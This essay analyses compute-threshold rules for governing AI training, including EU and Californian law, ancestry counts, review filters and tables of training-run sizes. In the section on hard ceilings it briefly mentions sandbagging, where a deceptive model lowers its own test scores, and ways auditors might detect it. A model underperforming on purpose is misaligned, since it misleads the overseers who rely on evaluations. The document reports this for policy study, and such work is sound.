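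The one-third rule seems to have survived the revisions of 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from the end of July, describes new deadlines for other parts of the Act but still gives 10^23 as the test for a general-purpose model and mentions no change for modifiers. It dates the guidelines to 2026, but the European Commission's page dates them to 18 July 2025 and listed no revised version in May 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, answering questions about modified models, said responsibility may depend on the extent of the modification and on who controls the resulting system, and that the Office plans to talk to companies before using its formal powers.

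### Adding up a model's ancestry

Supporters of an ancestry count worry that a developer can get round a ceiling that covers only the new run by starting from a model somebody else has trained, or by training on text that a stronger model wrote. The count closes both routes by adding to the new run's compute the compute used to train the base model and any model that may have generated training data. It then does the same for the models used to make those, back through every earlier step.

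In the strictest version, a run needs no further accounting if it starts from random numbers and uses only data that provably existed before September 2021, joined in random order. The date presumably reflects how little online text then came from capable language models.

Aguirre would count every digital computation that could have changed a model's output if its result had been different, leaving one out only with a clear reason to think it made no difference. Each computation counts once, so the compute behind a base model that also generated the training data would not be counted twice. He would stop tracing back where a human has significantly changed the input. This stopping point is more practical than a cutoff date, because researchers keep producing new data, but it is easier to abuse. A company could pay editors to rework a stronger model's answers, and the operators would have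 to decide how much rewriting is significant.

Taken literally, both versions would cover far more than reused models. Recent web pages contain text from GPT-4, which took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and a dataset with one unedited GPT-4 answer would inherit the whole amount. A university training a small model on that dataset with 10^21 FLOP would exceed a 10^24 limit tenfold. Both versions also count computations that have nothing to do with AI. If a climate group trains a fast weather model on the output of a supercomputer simulation, it inherits the simulation's operations, and a machine running at 10^18 operations a second performs 2.6 × 10^24 in a month. A facility that wants to admit science should count only the AI models in a run's history, and should probably ignore public web text that nobody can trace.

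In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) suggest a milder rule for distillation and similar kinds of reuse, in which regulators would assume that starting from an existing model cuts the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. A model built this way with 5 × 10^23 FLOP could then count as 5 × 10^24, however much compute went into the teacher. An operator could apply this rule without tracing a model's lineage back more than one step, but the factor of ten is a rough estimate from experiments that were not designed to measure it.

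Existing laws use partial versions of the count. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission includes the compute that trained any existing parameters a developer builds on, but not the compute that trained a distillation teacher. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in effect since 1 January 2026. It requires transparency and risk management from developers, as the National Law Review explains, but does not ban training. It defines a frontier model as a general model trained on broad data with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

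Read alone, that definition would cover a copy of a 2 × 10^26 model that somebody had fine-tuned for an afternoon. But the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. On the plainest reading, the person who fine-tuned the copy has not used 10^26 operations and so has no duties as a frontier developer. The definition of a frontier model also doesn't mention teacher models or models that generated training data, so it counts the compute that produced a model's starting parameters but not the compute that produced its data.

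An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, handled fine-tuning separately. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than ten million dollars. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. California went from a separate threshold for fine-tuning to a single total, while the European officials replaced their total for modifiers with a ratio. California and Europe had different aims, and neither was trying to keep anyone from training a model.

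### One example under three rules

Suppose an applicant wants to adapt DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, with a run of 10^22 FLOP. The run uses 0.3% as much compute as the original training, so it passes the ratio rule. It also passes a separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, like the one in the MIRI draft. But its ancestry total is 3.31 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times an ancestry limit of 10^24 FLOP.

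If the applicant asks for 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the request is 15% of the original model's training compute and still passes the ratio rule, which would allow up to 1.1 × 10^24. But it is five times the post-training limit, and it raises the ancestry total to 3.8 × 10^24. The table also includes a small scientific model and a hypothetical applicant who has obtained a frontier model.

| New run | Base model | Ratio of one third | Post-training limit of 10^23 | Ancestry limit of 10^24 |
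|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | passes (0.3%) | passes | fails (3.31 × 10^24) |
| 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | passes (15%) | fails | fails (3.8 × 10^24) |
| 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | fails (100%) | passes | passes (2 × 10^22) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | passes (20%) | fails | fails (6 × 10^26) |

If B is the compute of the base model and L is the ancestry limit, the ratio rule allows an addition of B/3 and the ancestry rule allows L − B. With L at 10^24 FLOP, the two rules allow the same addition, 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, only when the base took 7.5 × 10^23. The ancestry rule allows more than the ratio rule for smaller bases and less for larger ones, and it allows nothing once the base reaches 10^24. The applicant with DeepSeek-V3 would therefore fail the ancestry rule even with a run of a single training step.

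### Where the ratio goes wrong

Used as a ceiling, the ratio gives the largest allowances to the models a frontier cap is most meant to restrict. Someone who brought a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP to the facility could add 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about 170 times the MIRI draft's limit for an entire new model. The ratio can also block very small jobs. Heim and Koessler mention Swift, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning used about twice as much compute as its pretraining. The European rule avoids most such cases because it applies only to general-purpose models, but a facility that copied the ratio would need to exempt small runs.

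One third is also a high threshold for detecting changes in what a model can do. Pistillo and Villalobos report that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute. They recommended that the United States start counting fine-tuning at 15%, a threshold that the run of 5 × 10^23 would just cross. Their paper also compares three families of fine-tuned models with their base models. Fine-tuning used less than 10% of the original compute in all three families, and the paper finds that it can still have a significant effect, particularly on narrow tasks.

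If a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's compute came after pretraining, the later training used only a quarter as much compute as the pretraining, and an outside developer who did the same would pass the one-third test. Yet that later training turned an ordinary language model into one of the best-known reasoning models of its time.

Some scholars would rather sort modifications by kind. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg in which system prompts, document lookup and minor fine-tuning are insubstantial, while substantial fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking are substantial. This would catch some small runs that greatly change a model. But the operator would still have to decide whether ordinary fine-tuning counts as minor, which the ratio was supposed to settle.

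Applying the ratio also requires knowing the original model's compute, which developers often withhold. The European substitutes for a missing figure usually produce a stricter limit. If nobody could estimate DeepSeek-V3's compute, the limit for adapting it would fall from 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to 3.3 × 10^22, and the run of 5 × 10^23 would exceed it. For a model that really took 5 × 10^26, the limit would fall from 1.7 × 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^24. A facility might welcome the stricter limit, but a chemistry group's approval would then depend on what a company on another continent had chosen to publish. Applicants also have a reason to overstate the base model's size under a ratio rule and to understate it under an ancestry count, so the operators should make their own estimate in both cases.

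The European Commission also treats all later training by the original developer as part of the same model's life, so the one-third rule applies only to other people. It would be a mistake for a facility to copy this, because a member who had trained a permitted model there could go on training it indefinitely. Even for outsiders, the ratio compounds if each modified model can serve as the base for the next. Eight successive additions of a third multiply the total compute by ten, so chaining modifications is one of several ways to split a large run into smaller ones.

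Very large modifications already happen. In March 2026 the software company Cursor confirmed that it had built its coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a Cursor executive's estimate that about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base. By that estimate, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the original, or nine times the one-third line. Composer 2 would at least have counted as a new model under a ratio rule, and also under a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion active parameters per token, so Cursor would have reached 10^23 FLOP after about half a trillion tokens, a small fraction of what developers usually use to train a model of this size.

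### Making room for older models

An ancestry limit stops people from disguising a large total as a small run, but at 10^24 FLOP it also bars nearly all adaptation of strong models. The chemistry group's fine-tuning job needs only 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP. But if the developer trained the 70-billion-parameter base model on 15 trillion tokens, that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the limit would bar the group from fine-tuning a model that already exists and that it had no part in training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and would remain usable, unless its developer had distilled it from a larger model.

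Raising the limit helps only partly. With an ancestry limit of 10^25 FLOP, the chemistry group could go ahead, but another applicant could add 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP to DeepSeek-V3, twice as much as its original training used. That is too much for a facility that wants to keep out new frontier models. Counting the starting model's compute makes more sense in Aguirre's scheme, which sets its ban at a much higher threshold and so leaves room for licensed work on strong models.

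The alternative is for a facility to exempt every model released before a fixed date and count its training as zero. Only the new compute then matters for the two DeepSeek-V3 runs, and both pass an ancestry limit of 10^24 FLOP. The larger run exceeds a limit only if there is also a post-training limit of 10^23. With both limits, the rules for old models are much the same as in the MIRI draft, and the ancestry count mainly affects newer ones. Suppose somebody trains a new model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and two later groups each continue its training with 9 × 10^22. Each run is within the limit for its kind, but the third would bring the total to 1.08 × 10^24, so the facility would refuse it.

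A cutoff date would force scientists to work with ageing base models or spend more of their allowance bringing them up to date. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points to an exemption that would avoid this problem. It recommends that developers leave out the compute behind existing open resources but count the teacher models they use for distillation. A group adapting DeepSeek-V3 would then count only its own run, while a group that had trained a student model on a closed frontier model's answers would also have to count the teacher. Later evidence on distillation makes this second case important.

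The problem with permanently exempting open models is that the exemption expands whenever a developer releases a stronger one. If a developer elsewhere released a much stronger model next month, everyone at the facility could start from it without using any of their allowance. Members who have agreed only not to train new frontier models themselves might accept this, since the released model would still exist if they refused to exempt it. Members who worry about what people can do with a strong base model and a little extra training should prefer to exempt only models released before a fixed date, adding later models to the list after someone has examined each one.

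Both rules and both exemptions require the operators to know which model a run starts from, and applicants may not volunteer this. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the connection came out only after Kimi employees examined the model, and a Cursor co-founder called the omission a mistake. A facility can require applicants to submit the starting parameters with the job. It can then compare them with published models and check that a run described as starting from scratch begins with random numbers. Tracing the models that wrote the training data is much harder, because text files contain no reliable record of where their sentences came from.

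## The case for using compute only as a first filter

With a fixed ceiling, a ratio or an ancestry count, operators refuse any job whose number is too high. Some researchers think the number of operations is too poor a guide to danger to justify refusing a job on that basis alone. They would use it to select jobs for closer review, and base the decision on that review.

Heim and Koessler made the standard case for using compute as a first filter in 2024. Models trained with more compute tend to have lower prediction error, models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. These are all loose correlations, and risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions cope with attacks. Compute is therefore a very crude measure of risk, but it has practical advantages. A developer can calculate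 it before training starts, and whoever owns the chips can check it without reading the code. It is also hard to manipulate, because a developer who cuts compute without changing methods gets a weaker model. By contrast, a developer may be able to lower a model's test scores without making it much less capable.

Proponents of using compute only as a first filter conclude that the cruder the measure, the lighter and more reversible its consequences should be. Crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the results should decide which precautions the developer must take. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a full ecological assessment. The EU's AI Act also allows a developer above 10^25 FLOP to try to show that its model poses no systemic risk.

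Heim and Koessler were writing for regulators, who usually let training go ahead while they review it. A facility can instead hold the job until the review is over. It can also set a filter lower than it would set a ceiling, because a filter that is too low mostly wastes reviewers' time rather than stopping harmless research, as a ceiling would. A centre with 1,000 H100s could finish at most about six jobs of 10^23 FLOP in a week, so a filter at 10^23 FLOP would trigger few reviews. National regulators could find it harder to keep up. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) accepts the argument for a filter but projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

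### Whether compute tracks risk well enough

Sara Hooker, who ran the research lab Cohere For AI at the time, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute is a bad filter too. She thinks the link between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. Better data, training methods and ways of using a finished model can raise a model's abilities while adding little or nothing to the operation count, so small models that deserve an audit would escape one.

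Hooker's evidence about particular models is now dated. Between about 2022 and 2024, the average score of the best small models (up to 13 billion parameters) on a public leaderboard rose from 39% to 77%. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, an older model with more than twenty times as many parameters. The gap in training compute was only about fivefold, because Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens. That took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. The comparison still supports Hooker's case, since a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed the better model and blocked the worse one.

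Later developments have both strengthened and weakened her objection. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) strengthens it by pointing out that developers can make a model more capable by using more compute each time it answers, so a model trained below a threshold might match models trained above it. This has limits, since a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in that compute. But the operators of a facility that meters training cannot know how much compute people will later use to run the model elsewhere.

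Hooker complained that no deployed model had reached the American threshold of 10^26, but the largest runs of 2025 appear to have passed it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from the GPT-4 era, replied to such sceptics that the leading language models had consistently been trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear there first. DeepSeek-R1 has since come close to the frontier with far less compute, which weakens this argument. The argument is still plausible for the first appearance of a new ability, but less so for when a small run can reproduce it.

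Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Regulators would rank models on an index that combines compute with other measures, and audit the top 5 to 10% each year. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so rises with incomes. Regulators could also rank biology models separately from general ones. This is a sensible way to spend a fixed audit budget, but it works badly as a cap. If every member of a facility trained larger models next year, the cutoff would rise too, and a job that needed review this year would no longer need it.

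### Data instead of scale

Gupta and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, object that compute thresholds ignore training data. A model with trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about designing chemical weapons, while a small model with the right data can beat a large one at a particular task. They cite UniLSeg, a 170-million-parameter model that scored 81.7 on a standard test of picking out objects in images, compared with 73.4 for Google's 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma. They also cite a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that outperformed GPT-3.5 at answering questions after researchers fine-tuned it to use retrieved documents.

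These results also date from 2024 or earlier and concern narrow tasks. They don't show that a small model can match a frontier model in general capability, so they are stronger evidence against a ceiling meant to stop dangerous models than against one meant to stop frontier models.

Gupta and colleagues want developers to filter dangerous material out of the data before training, and to document each dataset's source and contents. Diluting the material isn't enough, because models tend to memorise unusual examples even when they are a tiny share of the data. But nobody can read trillions of tokens, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that automated filters are far from perfect.

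A harder problem is what the paper calls derivation, where a model works out something that none of its sources contains. In 2024 it was unclear how well models could do this, but OpenAI's automated research intern suggests that they have improved since. If a model can fill in missing steps, removing the page that describes them from the training data achieves less. Data review therefore looks more useful for specialised models than for the strongest general ones.

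### What a review would involve

An applicant would first declare a purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes know-your-customer rules under which a provider records who the customer is, who owns and runs the organisation, and what the computing is for. Operators could check part of this from the outside, using software that monitors power use, network traffic and chip activity. Such software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. It might expose an applicant who booked a climate simulation and trained an AI model instead, but it wouldn't distinguish training a protein model from training a chatbot.

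Reviewers need to see the data and the code to judge what a training run could produce. A model whose only tokens are the twenty amino acids will not learn to write software, however much compute is used to train it. If the training files also contain web text, reviewers should ask why. Checking samples of the data while the job runs would make it harder for a developer to submit one dataset for approval and train on another.

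The operators could then release chip-hours in instalments and test the model at each checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. A useful test includes some fine-tuning, since a little extra training may bring out abilities that the raw model doesn't show. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises leaving a margin of safety and comparing the risk with a suitable base case. For a biology model, the base case might be what the same people could do with existing software. Before the job starts, the operators should also write down the result that would stop it, because agreeing on one is much harder after a group has used half its allowance.

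### Lower thresholds for sensitive subjects

Reviewers may want to see smaller training runs in fields where a mistake would be especially harmful. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 set a lower reporting threshold for biology. Developers had to report plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA, RNA or protein sequences. They also had to report how they protected the model's parameters and what their safety tests found, but the order did not forbid the training. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

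By mid-2024, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded the biology threshold by a factor of six. Hooker saw no sign that it and similar models were clearly riskier than earlier ones, and suspected that the threshold was too low. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether biology should have a compute threshold. They found little research relating compute to ability in specialised biological tools, whose performance depends more on data quality. These tools also needed about a hundred times less compute than general models, so a threshold low enough to matter would cover very many laboratories.

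The special threshold also applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, so a developer could keep that data below half of the total and face only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. For example, a 10^25 FLOP run that used a tenth of its compute on protein sequences would have included 10^24 FLOP of biological training. That is ten times the special threshold, yet the developer would not have had to report it. A facility could close this gap by counting the operations used on sensitive data, regardless of what other data the run includes.

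A low threshold for biology makes more sense in a filter than in a ceiling. Protein modelling is sensitive, but it is also one of the main kinds of science a facility would want to support. With a filter, reviewers can look at more of these jobs and still approve most of them.

### Limiting measured capability

If ability is what matters, a rule could limit ability directly. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discussed several such rules for American companies in *How to pace the US frontier*, which defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified capability level is developed. The group's longer-term plan for an international agreement also limits ability. According to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox, countries would pause in the mid-2030s at AI that is like top human experts but cheaper and faster.

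In two proposals for American companies, the rule that auditors check from day to day concerns compute or dates rather than capabilities. One would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. The government would measure the abilities of their models, including unreleased ones, and adjust those shares if progress was too fast. The other proposal would let companies use AI for AI research only if it was below a certain capability, but the preferred version replaces the capability score with a waiting period, so that companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for that research.

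Ideally, the group would limit risk itself. Independent assessors with inside access would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government might require the chance of an existential catastrophe to stay below 1% a month. This would reward a company for choosing a slower but safer method, which no compute limit does. However, the AI Futures Project warns that companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates, and that a hostile government could use the judgements to punish a company it disliked. It would also be easier to prove that a company had cheated on a compute limit than on a risk limit.

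A shared facility could adopt a simpler capability limit, under which no model trained there may score above an agreed level on a set of private tests. This suits a ban on frontier models because frontier models are defined by their capability. It would also catch an unusually efficient run that stayed under a compute ceiling. But the operators could not use it to judge an application, because the model can't be tested until it has been trained.

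### Why some still want a hard ceiling

A model can't be tested until it exists, and by then somebody may be able to steal it. For anyone who fears, as MIRI does, that a sufficiently dangerous model could not be contained, this is close to a decisive objection to relying on tests. Testing checkpoints during training helps, but a worrying ability could appear between two checkpoints, and each saved copy also has to be guarded.

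The tests can also miss abilities a model has. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that it is difficult to prove a model cannot do something, that a small change in a question's wording can change the answer, and that companies can choose the tests that suit them. A company or a deceptive model might also lower the scores on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks and having AI systems search the company's research for signs of it. That may work at a company where auditors see everything, but a facility sees only the jobs that run on its own chips.

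Every case also requires judgement, and reviewers at a research centre will often know the applicants. Some will depend on them for future collaborations. When a member state's favourite project comes up for review, a limit of 10^23 FLOP is easier to defend than an expert's opinion that the project seems worrying.

These objections are strongest for large general-purpose models, which have too many possible abilities to test, and weaker for a model with one kind of input and a short list of plausible dangers. Heim and Koessler would accept a compute threshold with direct consequences if it were high enough to affect only a few well-funded organisations. So a facility could refuse general pretraining above a high compute threshold and review specialised work of any size, but it would need reviewers who can distinguish the two.

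### A protein model under both rules

Suppose a group wants to train a protein model to help design industrial enzymes. With 100 billion parameters and about 830 billion training tokens, the run would take 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 6 to 15 days on 1,000 H100s.

Under a hard ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, the operators refuse the application the same day. The group could cut both the model and the data by a little more than half, to about 45 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, and apply again. Nobody could say with much confidence how much scientific value the smaller run would lose.

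With a filter at 10^23 FLOP, the job's size only triggers a review. The reviewers confirm that the vocabulary is limited to amino acids, and a biosecurity specialist checks the data for toxins and for viruses that infect people. If they are satisfied, the operators might release the compute in five instalments of 10^23 FLOP, each about three days' work at the slower speed, and test a checkpoint after each. The table adds some variations, on the assumption that any job using human-virus data also goes to review, whatever its size.

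| Request | Hard ceiling of 10^23 FLOP | Filter with review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^23 FLOP, enzyme data only | refuse | review, then probably approve in instalments |
| 5 × 10^23 FLOP, including human viruses | refuse | review; remove those data, restrict access or refuse |
| 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half proteins and half web text | refuse | review as a general-purpose model |
| 9 × 10^22 FLOP, human viruses only | accept | review |

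The ceiling gives the first three applicants the same answer regardless of what they are building, and it lets the fourth start without review. The filter handles these cases better if the reviewers are competent and the applicants are honest about their data. After approval, however, someone who obtained the finished enzyme model could fine-tune it on 100 million tokens of virus data with about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of either threshold. The rule about virus data would catch this at the facility, but to prevent it elsewhere, the operators would have to make approval depend on who receives the model's parameters.

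## Whether permitted jobs are smaller than frontier training

Ceilings and filters both sort jobs by size, so they work only if the jobs they are meant to allow are smaller than the ones they are meant to stop. Ordinary fine-tuning is about a million times smaller than the largest known training run. The gap is much narrower for the biggest scientific models and for language models that public institutions train. Reinforcement learning is also a problem because it can now take more compute than training a whole model once did.

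The table gives the size of seventeen jobs. Where developers published only chip-hours or a cost, it gives a range based on 16-bit arithmetic at 20% to 40% of an H100's peak speed. The fifth column shows the lowest of five ceilings (10^22, 10^23, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP) that would allow the job, counting only its new compute. The last column shows how the job would be treated under the MIRI draft treaty, which requires approval at 10^22 FLOP and above, and bans post-training above 10^23 and other training above 10^24.

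| Kind | Job | FLOP | Basis | Lowest ceiling that admits it | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens | 4 × 10^20 | 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion | 10^22 | no approval needed |
| Adaptation | RedWhale, a Korean version of an existing model | 7 × 10^20 | 498 H100-hours at 40% utilisation | 10^22 | no approval needed |
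| Adaptation | Olmo 3 32B, one pass over its post-training data | 9 × 10^21 | 6 × 32 billion × 45 billion | 10^22 | no approval needed |
| Adaptation | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, reinforcement learning | 1 to 2 × 10^23 | 200 chips for four weeks | 10^23 or 10^24 | probably banned |
| Adaptation | DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning | 1 to 2 × 10^23 | 147,000 chip-hours | 10^24 | banned |
| Adaptation | Apertus 1.5 70B, continued pretraining | 8 × 10^23 | 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion | 10^24 | banned |
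| Adaptation | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, reinforcement learning | 1 to 2 × 10^24 | $2.6 million at $2 per chip-hour | 10^24 or 10^25 | banned |
| Science | GraphCast, a weather model | about 10^22 | 32 chips for four weeks | 10^22 or 10^23 | close to the approval line |
| Science | Brain-imaging models, all runs together | 9.4 × 10^22 | developers' figure | 10^23 | approval at most |
| Science | xTrimoPGLM, a protein model | 6 × 10^23 | six times the former US biology threshold | 10^24 | approval |
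| Science | ESM3, a protein model | about 1.1 × 10^24 | commonly reported figure | 10^25 | banned without a carve-out |
| Science | Evo 2, a DNA model | about 2.2 × 10^24 | 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion | 10^25 | banned without a carve-out |
| Open language model | EngGPT2 | 5.7 × 10^22 | developers' figure | 10^23 | approval |
| Open language model | Lucie 7B | about 10^23 | 6 × 7 billion × 2.3 trillion | 10^23 | approval |
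| Open language model | Olmo 3 7B | 2.6 × 10^23 | developers' figure | 10^24 | approval |
| Open language model | Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10^24 | developers' estimate | 10^25 | banned |
| Frontier | Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | outside estimate | 10^27 | banned |

The frontier figure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training. It lists xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known run. There are only guesses, not comparable published estimates, for the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI also finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest runs today are probably bigger than Grok 4's.

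### Fine-tuning and most scientific models

Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens, which is a large dataset for adapting a model, takes only 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A ceiling of 10^22 FLOP would allow almost 24 billion tokens for the same model. *RedWhale* (2024) describes teaching an existing model Korean with 9.7 billion tokens, which took 498 hours on a single H100.

Adaptation takes little compute because it uses little data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives token counts for two families of open models. The developers of SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, used about 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training and 37.5 billion during it. The developers of Olmo 3, who also publish their data and code, used about 6.1 trillion and 45 billion. In both cases the post-training data is less than 1% of the total.

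Most scientific models are also small by these standards. Google DeepMind is usually reported to have trained GraphCast, its weather model, for four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips, each with a peak of 275 trillion operations a second. That comes to 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP at peak speed, or about 9 × 10^21 FLOP at 40% utilisation. A weather group could repeat this work many times and stay well below a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

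*Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) describes a larger project that trained models on images of human brain tissue using JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. Pretraining took 9.42 × 10^22 FLOP across models of three sizes, which the researchers calculated from the models' design. An operator who instead estimated the total from the 315,973 hours the chips ran, assuming 40% utilisation, would get 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is nearly five times too high, because the chips averaged about 8% of their 16-bit peak.

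Lucie 7B, an open language model trained on the French supercomputer Jean Zay, shows an even larger discrepancy. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that pretraining used 574,564 H100-hours on a corpus of about 2.3 trillion tokens, counting repeats. The token count gives an estimate of about 10^23 FLOP, while the chip-hours give 8 × 10^23 at 40% utilisation. Part of the difference may be training beyond a single pass over that corpus. The two estimates for this one job are close to the draft treaty's two limits, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of only 1.4 on average, but their sample was made up of well-documented models. Public research codes may run much less efficiently, and a facility that converts chip-hours to FLOP at a standard rate would then penalise them by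 overstating their compute.

### Scientific and public models above 10^24

The biggest biology models are well above these sizes. ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, has 98 billion parameters and is commonly reported to have taken just over 10^24 FLOP to train. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. The true figure may be somewhat different because the formula leaves out some of the extra computation needed for very long sequences, which Evo 2 processes.

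ESM3 exceeds a ceiling of 10^24 by less than 10%. The European Commission accepts estimates with errors of up to 30%, so an honest applicant could have declared ESM3 as just under the limit. Evo 2 exceeds the limit by too much for that. A ceiling of 10^24 with no exceptions would stop two of the best-known scientific models of recent years, though an exemption for biology would allow both.

Public language models exceed the draft treaty's limit for a new model by more. Apertus is a family of fully open models from two Swiss universities, ETH Zürich and EPFL, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that training the 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours. The FLOP count is almost seven times the treaty limit and twice that of DeepSeek-V3.

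Apertus was still far from the frontier. Its training took about a seventy-fifth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Apertus 1.5* that fully open models still trail models whose developers release only the parameters. On a test of retrieving information from texts of 128,000 tokens, the improved 70-billion-parameter version scored 65.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B, a Chinese open model less than half its size, scored 94.9%. A ceiling of 10^24 would therefore have blocked a public model that posed no challenge to the leading companies.

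Training compute for smaller open models ranges from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model its developers call sovereign, reports a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP and a cost of about €500,000. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP for Olmo 3 7B, which was trained on six trillion tokens. Olmo 3 also comes in a 32-billion-parameter size, and training a model that large on the same number of tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the draft treaty's limit.

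Parameter counts are a poor guide to which models fall under a ceiling, because developers now train small models on enormous amounts of text. *ÜberWeb* (2026) calculates 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP for Qwen3-4B and 1.7 × 10^24 for Qwen3-8B, each trained on 36 trillion tokens. Qwen3-8B exceeds a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP even though it can run on a single good graphics card. Its developers used the extra compute to improve a small model because small models are cheap to run.

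A ceiling of 10^25 would admit all of these. Epoch AI searched for models above that size in 2025 and identified 33, none of them a biology model. It put Meta's video generator Movie Gen slightly below 10^25 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 below 10^23. For about half of the listed models, Epoch AI had to infer the compute from test scores or other indirect evidence. When it checked the test-score method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size is enough to put some models on the wrong side of 10^25, but it is much smaller than the gap between Apertus and Grok 4.

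### Post-training as frontier training

At the end of 2024, post-training could still be a tiny part of a strong model's training compute. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), post-training took 5,000 of the model's 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2%. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips but the same speed at 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

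DeepSeek then made its reasoning model, R1, by applying much more reinforcement learning to the same base. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, puts this extra training at 147,000 H800-hours, about 5% of the total. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives 100,000 hours for R1-Zero, an earlier version, or 3.75% of the base model's pretraining.

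These figures do not fit the estimate, cited by Erben and colleagues, that about a fifth of R1's compute came after pretraining. A fifth of MIRI's total for R1 would be 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the chips would have had to average one and a half times their 16-bit peak to do that much work in 147,000 chip-hours. At 20% to 40% utilisation, 147,000 chip-hours would yield 1 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. R1's reinforcement learning would then have used at most twice the draft treaty's post-training limit, not eight times as the higher estimate implied. The limit is about the compute it took to turn a good language model into one of the best reasoning models of early 2025.

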